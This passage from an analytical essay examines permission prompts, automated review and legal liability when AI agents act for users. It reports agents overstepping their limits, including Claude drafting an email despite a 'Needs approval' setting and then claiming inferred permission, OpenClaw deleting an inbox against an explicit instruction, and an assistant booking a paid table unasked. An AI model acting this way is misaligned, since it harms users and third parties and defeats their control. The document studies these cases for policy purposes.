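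It is worse for a model to decide when the user has asked to. The Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval" for connected services. Michael and Roesner selected it for creating email drafts, and Claude then created a draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft matters little, since nobody receives it, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so no setting ensured that the user would be asked every time.

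Asking before each action doesn't always produce better consent. In Anthropic's test, 910 people approved a dangerous command, and presumably few of them meant to. A system that learned from those approvals would learn to allow dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline.

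Refusals are ambiguous too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who won't let an agent open her password file might want it to find another way, or to do nothing that needs her password. A prompt with only "Allow" and "Deny" doesn't let her specify which she means.

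Users who consent to automated review must also trust whoever supplies the reviewer. Anthropic says that automated review lets its agent work for longer without interruption, and that users at organisations that adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. That benefits users, but it also benefits a company that sells the agent's work. An employer could reasonably want a reviewer from another supplier, or at least a record of the actions the reviewer allowed. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have few records to consult after an accident.

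### Which actions need a person

The earlier example put the harm that justifies asking at 50 prompts' worth of trouble, assuming that 2 in every 100 commands are unwanted and the user refuses both. People who miss some of the unwanted commands get less out of being asked, so the harm has to be greater:

harm that justifies asking = trouble of one prompt ÷ (share of actions that are unwanted × share of those that the person refuses)

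| Share of unwanted actions that the person refuses | Harm that justifies asking, in prompts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants, asked every time) | 84 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 368 |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 prompts) | 1,000 |

Reversibility matters because it limits the harm an action can do. If restoring a folder from a backup takes as much trouble as answering 30 prompts, asking first isn't worthwhile even for a perfectly attentive user. But asking may be worthwhile even when the user is tired if the folder holds the only copy of a dissertation.

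The damage agents do is often permanent. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report serious problems than minor ones, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

Software can make many actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. YoloFS asks the user beforehand only when the agent tries to open something that no rule covers, such as a secret key, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

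YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly destroyed files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the changes for part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as with Claude Code's prompts at the time, and users made 0.4 decisions per task instead of 0.9.

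The projects in the destructive tasks had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to see. After a long session, a user might face hundreds of changes at once, and 55% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already found large changes difficult to review. An undo button also helps only if the user notices the mistake. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when the user noticed, 10% of users found out late and another 8% never did.

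Rolling back a file system cannot undo an email, a public post or a payment to a stranger. For these actions, the user should decide before the agent acts, and the prompt should plainly state what will happen and whether anyone can undo it. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers involved limiting agents' actions or making them visible or reversible.

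Automated review could help by choosing which questions to ask. In Yan's second group, 7 of the 10 prompts concerned overreach, and participants refused 54% of those. By the formula, asking was therefore worthwhile if an overreach did more harm than the trouble of answering about three prompts. That threshold would be higher for real agents, which overreach much less often. It is also uncertain whether fewer prompts make people more attentive. The second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and refused no larger a share of the overreaches, but a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

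Users can also intervene without being prompted. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and checked the result. Since users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, the planning stage may be a better time to ask what the agent may delete or whom it may contact. The agent would then need to ask again only before an irreversible action that wasn't in the plan.

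Anthropic already treats some actions as too risky for its automated reviewer to approve. Under automated review, the agent can't send code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks it to. The user has to leave that mode or run the command herself, which is much harder to do by reflex than clicking "Allow". Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use.

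## Who pays when an agent acts under a default permission?

In 2026 the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved (Vogel, 2026, in *EqualAI CEO*, retelling a story from *Forbes*). The restaurant had presumably held the table in good faith.

Yeh might have a dispute with the restaurant over whether he owes the fee, and another with the company behind Instinct over whether it should pay him back. Contract law has fairly well-developed answers to the first question, but the second depends much more on the company's terms of service.

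### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Agency law deals with people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American definition, from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Under that definition, a principal agrees that another person, the agent, may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with the power to change the principal's legal position.

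If Yeh had asked a human assistant, his liability for the fee would depend on the assistant's authority. *Actual authority* covers whatever the assistant reasonably believes Yeh wants, based on what Yeh has said and done. Someone told to find a table would not usually have actual authority to book one. *Apparent authority* covers what the restaurant reasonably believes the assistant may do, as long as that belief is based on something Yeh did. If Yeh had always honoured the bookings the assistant made there over the years, the restaurant could hold Yeh to this one too. If the assistant had neither kind of authority, Yeh could refuse to pay, and the restaurant could generally claim its loss from the assistant.

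A restaurant can't claim $200 from a piece of software. The Restatement avoids this problem by treating computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. A malfunction therefore has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other tool. On this view, Yeh booked the table himself, much as if he had pressed the wrong button.

The choice between the two views matters most when an agent exceeds its authority. A principal can sometimes escape a deal because a human agent lacked the authority to make it. That defense doesn't apply to a tool, so a tool's user is bound more often.

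Scholars disagree about whether to keep the tool view. Desai and Riedl quote the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who wants society to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Ian Ayres, who co-developed the penalty-default theory, and Jack Balkin take a middle position in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions. They would judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards and hold responsible the people and companies that design, deploy and use them.

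Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly, because the incentives and penalties that discipline human agents don't work on software. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as unclear authority and rogue actions. Part of their solution is to build safeguards into the interfaces that agents use to reach other companies' systems. An airline, for example, could program its booking interface to reject any order without a separate payment confirmation. They also find that computer science has no equivalent of the human agent's duty of loyalty, and want developers to train agents to be loyal.

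Their objection is convincing for the software but doesn't apply to the company that supplies it, because a company is a legal person and can be an agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood warn providers of shopping agents that they may become their customers' legal agents and owe them an agent's duties. An agent who disregards the principal's instructions must generally compensate the principal for the resulting loss, so on this theory Instinct's provider would owe Yeh his $200. The provider's terms may deny that it is anyone's agent, but courts look at the actual relationship as well as the label.

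### Defaults in the statutes

Legislators have written both default and mandatory rules that apply to automated transactions or to harm caused by software.

| Rule | What it provides | Can the parties contract out? |
|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), automated contracts | Software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it | Yes |
| UETA, errors | A person can undo her own mistake if the other side's software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it | No |
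| US rules on unauthorised payments | The law limits what a consumer loses when someone uses her card or account without authority | Only in the consumer's favour |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | An automated system's action counts as the action of the party using the system | Yes, by agreeing on another procedure for attributing actions |
| California's 2025 law on AI defences | A defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously | It has no waiver clause, and a contract can't bind an injured outsider |
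| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, including software | No |

Under the first rule, Yeh can't escape the booking just because no human approved it. The second rule looks more promising for Yeh. Stern and Greenwood read it as letting a customer reverse a purchase if her shopping agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. Their example is an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They also say no disclaimer can remove this right, and the Act expressly bars the parties from varying the rule.

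But the Act's wording covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. That includes a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a shop's website, but it doesn't easily include one whose own agent orders 100 mugs, because she made no error and the agent isn't the shop's. Even where the rule applies, the shopper must notify the shop promptly, return the mugs and not have benefited from them. UETA is in force in 49 states, but Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that its rules on errors are largely untested for this kind of purchase.

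Otherwise she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which may help if the seller had reason to know that something was wrong. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent mentions the Texas conference in a note to the hotel, the customer has a much better chance of cancelling.

The payment rules protect users less than many of them probably assume. An American consumer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. For debit cards and bank transfers, the limit rises if she is slow to report the problem. But if she gives her card to someone who then spends more than she allowed, she is liable under the official commentary until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The commentary was written for relatives and co-workers, but an agent with saved card details is in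 a similar position. If software isn't a "person" under these rules, a bank could say that the consumer made the payment herself. So the limit probably wouldn't help Yeh.

Under the model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, the other party can't rely on an automated action if that party knew or should have known that the system's user could not reasonably have expected it. A shop that receives an order for 100 mugs from a customer who has always bought one at a time might lose the sale, but a restaurant has no reason to be suspicious of a dinner booking. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

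California's law took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from blaming the software's autonomy, though Vogel describes it as a limit on companies. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Air Canada had already tried a defense like the one California bars. When its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

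The EU directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness for injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. A family whose agent deletes its photographs might have a claim, unless a backup can restore them free of charge. Yeh would have no claim, because a cancellation fee is a purely financial loss. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, though a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

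None of these rules directly covers who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions and the user wants her money back from the provider.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted much of Summer Yue's email, as Fortune (2026) and many other outlets reported. Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and had added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her main one.

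Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshot of her conversation with the agent. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Yue asked the agent what it was doing and tried to stop it from her phone, then ran to the computer hosting it. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Gizmodo says it deleted the entire inbox.

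Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, blames the loss on "context window compaction". A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue's large inbox apparently triggered this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. She had given that instruction in the conversation, so it could be lost this way. A program setting that required a click before any deletion would have stayed in force after the summary.

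Suppose a court could choose among four rules to decide a claim for the lost emails. The last column shows how each rule would apply if Yue had clicked "Allow" on a prompt showing the deletion command.

| Rule | Who pays on the actual facts | Who pays if she had clicked "Allow" |
|---|---|---|
| The user always pays | Yue | Yue |
| The provider always pays | The provider | The provider |
| The provider pays unless it recorded a specific approval | The provider | Yue |
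| Whoever set the permission pays | Disputed | Probably Yue |

Making the user bear the loss every time is simple, and it encourages people to keep backups and test an agent before trusting it. But Yue did test her agent and gave it a clear instruction. If a specialist in AI safety didn't foresee that a bigger inbox would erase her instruction, most users won't either. An agent's developers are much better placed to discover and prevent this.

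Making the provider pay every time gives it a strong reason to fix such faults. But it also makes careful users subsidise those who give an agent full access and keep no backups, just as ordinary shippers subsidised high-loss ones when the carrier had to pay in full. And a provider that has to pay for losses from risks the user really did choose will restrict what its agent can do, even for people who understand those risks.

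Making whoever set the permission pay seems fair, but the parties can describe the permission in different ways. Yue gave the agent access to her inbox, including the power to delete messages, but told it not to use that power yet. The developers let the model delete messages without a check that the program enforced. They could say that Yue set the permission by granting access, and she could say that they set it by leaving out the check.

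This rule works better for settings that someone has plainly changed. A user who turns off an agent's permission checks would bear the resulting loss, unless the provider had already turned them off by default, in which case the provider would bear it. In an office, the loss might fall on the employer whose administrator chose the setting. Providers would then have a reason to start with cautious defaults, but also to coax users into loosening them, as American banks did with overdrafts.

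In the actual case, there may also be no provider to hold liable. OpenClaw is open-source software, and Yue ran it on her own Mac mini. Making volunteers pay for the failures of code they gave away would probably stop many of them from publishing it. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity for much the same reason. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells can still be liable.

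### Does liability make providers ask?

The rule that makes the provider bear the loss unless it recorded a specific approval is a penalty default. To avoid it, the provider has to tell the user what the agent is about to do and get her agreement. In Yue's case, a provider facing this rule would have wanted the program itself to stop before the first deletion and show her the list.

This works only if the provider cannot use a general disclaimer to shift losses to the user. If one sentence in its terms of service can move every loss to the user, the provider has no reason to ask about any particular action. The law would therefore have to set the altering rule so that only the user's approval of a specific action shifts the loss.

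The rule's main weakness is that it rewards providers for collecting clicks, whether or not users understand what they are approving. It could also penalise a safer design. If an agent attempted 1,000 dangerous commands that would each do the same damage, then at the rates in Anthropic's test, permission prompts would let about 864 through and automated review about 110. The provider would pay for none of the 864, because each would have a recorded approval, but for all of the 110, because no user had approved them. A provider that cared only about liability would therefore choose prompts, even though they would allow almost eight times as much damage.

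The provider could also run the automated review and require users to approve every action with a click. That would be about as safe as the review alone, but users would again have to answer every prompt, just to give the provider evidence.

Courts could correct this by refusing to count some of the clicks. Leaving aside what the two designs cost to run, the provider prefers automated review when:

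share of clicks that courts reject × 864 > 110

This holds once courts reject about 13% of the approval clicks as uninformed. Courts could still accept most approvals, but they would have to examine them seriously enough that a provider could not count on every click being upheld.

A court could ask whether the prompt stated plainly what the action was and that it was irreversible, and whether the user had seen fifty similar prompts in the previous hour. It could also ask for the provider's own tests. If most testers approve a planted command that would destroy their files, a customer's click on the same screen is poor evidence that she meant to destroy hers. This scrutiny would give providers a reason to write better prompts, but it might also discourage them from testing.

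Some providers may prefer to pay for losses and raise their prices, as Boardman thinks insurers do. Users would then at least have a kind of insurance, which for small losses may be more useful than another permission request.

### Is an approved prompt the user's decision?

The case for holding a user to her approval starts with her knowledge of her own files, which a prompt gives her the chance to use. She is also the last person who can stop a deletion. Contract law generally holds people to what they sign, even if they didn't read it, because otherwise nobody could rely on a signature. If approvals never bound users, a provider could not safely let them make risky choices, and an expert who wanted her agent to clear a disk would have to do it by hand. Disregarding every approval would also be paternalistic.

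The provider, however, decides when a prompt appears, how it is worded and how many come before it. People usually sign a contract once, with time to read it, while a programmer may click "Allow" dozens of times in an afternoon. If the prompt shows only a command that runs a file, a user who approves it hasn't meaningfully agreed to what the file contains.

A sensible compromise is to treat the click as a decision only about what the prompt disclosed. If the prompt says "Permanently delete 214 emails" and the user allows it, she bears the loss. If it shows only a line of code, and an ordinary user could not have seen that the code deletes emails, the provider bears the loss. Courts already read unclear insurance policies against the insurer for similar reasons, and Boardman's doubts about that doctrine are weaker here because a prompt can state in one short sentence what is about to happen.

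Standing rules are a harder case. Suppose a user allows her agent to "manage email" in March, and in May the agent deletes her inbox. She approved a specific program, but with only a vague description of what it could do. Under the compromise, the provider would bear this loss unless it had explained that managing email includes deleting it. Providers would have good reason to separate permission to read an inbox from permission to send or delete email, which Vogel also recommends.

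### Disclaimers and logs

Software companies commonly supply their products "as is" and limit their liability. American courts often enforce such terms when the customer had fair notice of them, especially in contracts between businesses. So in practice, the default in the United States is that users bear many of the losses an agent causes, however the prompts were worded.

Stern and Greenwood found that many suppliers of language models use their contracts to shift liability onto the companies that build agents on those models. These companies must accept one-way indemnities, which are promises to cover the supplier's losses, and sometimes unlimited liability for certain claims. A small company selling a shopping agent may therefore be unable to disclaim liability to some of its customers or to recover anything from the supplier whose model made the mistake.

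Contracts often do not specify who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis for senior executives and found this gap in the imaginary company's vendor contracts. The company's records were also not detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done.

A rule that depends on a recorded approval is only as good as the record. To prove that a user authorised a deletion, a provider would need to show at least:

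- which account and which person gave the approval, and when
- the exact text on the screen, including any option that was already selected
- the action that the agent proposed and the action that it then carried out
- the permission settings in force at the time, and who had last changed them
- whether a person, a standing rule or a second model let the action through

The third item matters because an agent can get approval for one thing and do another. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a fuller record that they call "decision–action lineage". It covers the data the agent started with, its inference and decision, the action and its effect, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. That would help show which program went wrong when several companies' programs are involved.

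The log must also be separate from the model's memory. In Yue's case, the agent apparently lost her instruction when it summarised the conversation, but her messages still showed that she had given it. If the summary had been the only record, it might have looked as though she had set no limit.

Companies need to keep these records for longer than they might expect. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public list of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, so a company that deleted its logs after a month would have had no record of what happened in at least half of these cases. But a complete log of what an agent did in someone's inbox is itself sensitive. A provider could reduce the risk by recording only the agent's action, for example that it deleted message 4,012, and not keeping a copy of the message.

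The provider should have to prove that the user approved the action, since it usually holds the log. A user can't easily prove that she never clicked to approve. If she had to, a provider with poor records would win more often than one with good records. The EU directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence follows the same logic.

### People who approved nothing

An agent's prompts and settings concern the user and the provider, but the agent can also harm third parties. When Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address, the person harmed was a customer. By contrast, a colleague whose folder an agent deletes from a shared drive never saw a prompt or accepted any terms, so neither the user's click nor the provider's disclaimer can remove any claim the colleague has.

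The colleague may still struggle to find someone who will pay. California's law stops the user and the provider from blaming the agent, but they can still blame each other. The user can say that the provider's software malfunctioned, and the provider can say that the user authorised the deletion.

One solution is to let the injured outsider recover from either the user or the provider, and to use the four rules only to decide how those two share the loss. The outsider would not have to work out who set which permission, which only the user and the provider can know. This may be harsh on a user who pays for a provider's mistake and then has to pursue a large company for the money, so the case for starting with the provider is stronger when the user is a consumer.

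Developers and operators may eventually face criminal liability in the worst cases. Vogel reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to those whose agents recklessly cause damage.

### When the user agrees and the website doesn't

The owner of a website that an agent visits is also a third party, and may object even if the user has approved everything. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether the user's permission is enough.

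Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. A customer can log in to Amazon and tell the assistant to shop for her. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to send the signal that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it.

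Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's browser entered Amazon customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and she ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The statute punishes a person who gains access, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, so the customer gained access, with the tool's help.

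The court also relied on the principle that judges should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Comet's visits were hacking, the customers who sent it might be guilty of helping. An earlier case had gone against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. But Smith noted that in that case the court had only assumed that the company had gained access.

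On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restrict Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The decision left the August ruling in place and appears to be the latest in the case.

For now, a user's permission is probably enough to keep this kind of agent from violating the anti-hacking law on the West Coast. But the court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what its assistant does, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as gaining access itself. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

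Amazon has since taken up that suggestion. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's site, the accusation could reopen the question of access, since the August ruling was limited to the facts then before the court.

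Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. Customers who sent it to Amazon's shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Probably few of them read those conditions with an AI agent in mind. Amazon is relying on the same kind of thin consent as a chatbot provider that points to its terms of service.

Amazon has legitimate reasons to want a say. It claims that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' passwords, though Meta says the agent can't see them. Banks have similar worries. Vogel reports that one agent, without authorisation, called a bank to file a complaint, and that the head of JPMorgan Chase refuses to let in outside agents the bank hasn't vetted. A customer can share her own data, but she can't decide alone how much risk a bank should accept on its systems. Amazon also sells its own AI agents,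 so its objections may be partly about competition.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protects Perplexity by treating the visit as the customer's act. The customer could then lose her account if Amazon enforces its terms, because she agreed to them. But Perplexity, not the customer, decided that the assistant would not identify itself. Under a rule that held whoever set the permission responsible, Perplexity would be liable for that part of the breach.
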